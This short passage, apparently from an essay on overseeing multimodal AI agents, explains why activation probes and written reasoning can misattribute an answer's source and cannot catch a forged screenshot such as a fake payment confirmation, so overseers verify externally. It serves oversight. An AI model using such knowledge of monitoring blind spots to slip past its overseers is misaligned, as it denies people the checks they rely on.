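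When the image and the text both support the answer, changing only one of them may not change the answer. The model may have used both, or used one with the other as a backup, so a single label such as "came from the image" can be wrong even with perfect access to the activations. An overseer can still change both and check whether the answer changes to match.

Neither probes nor written reasoning will help if the screenshot is false. An agent that looks at a forged payment confirmation can read it correctly, describe it honestly and represent it faithfully in its activations, so the overseer has to check the payment with the bank.
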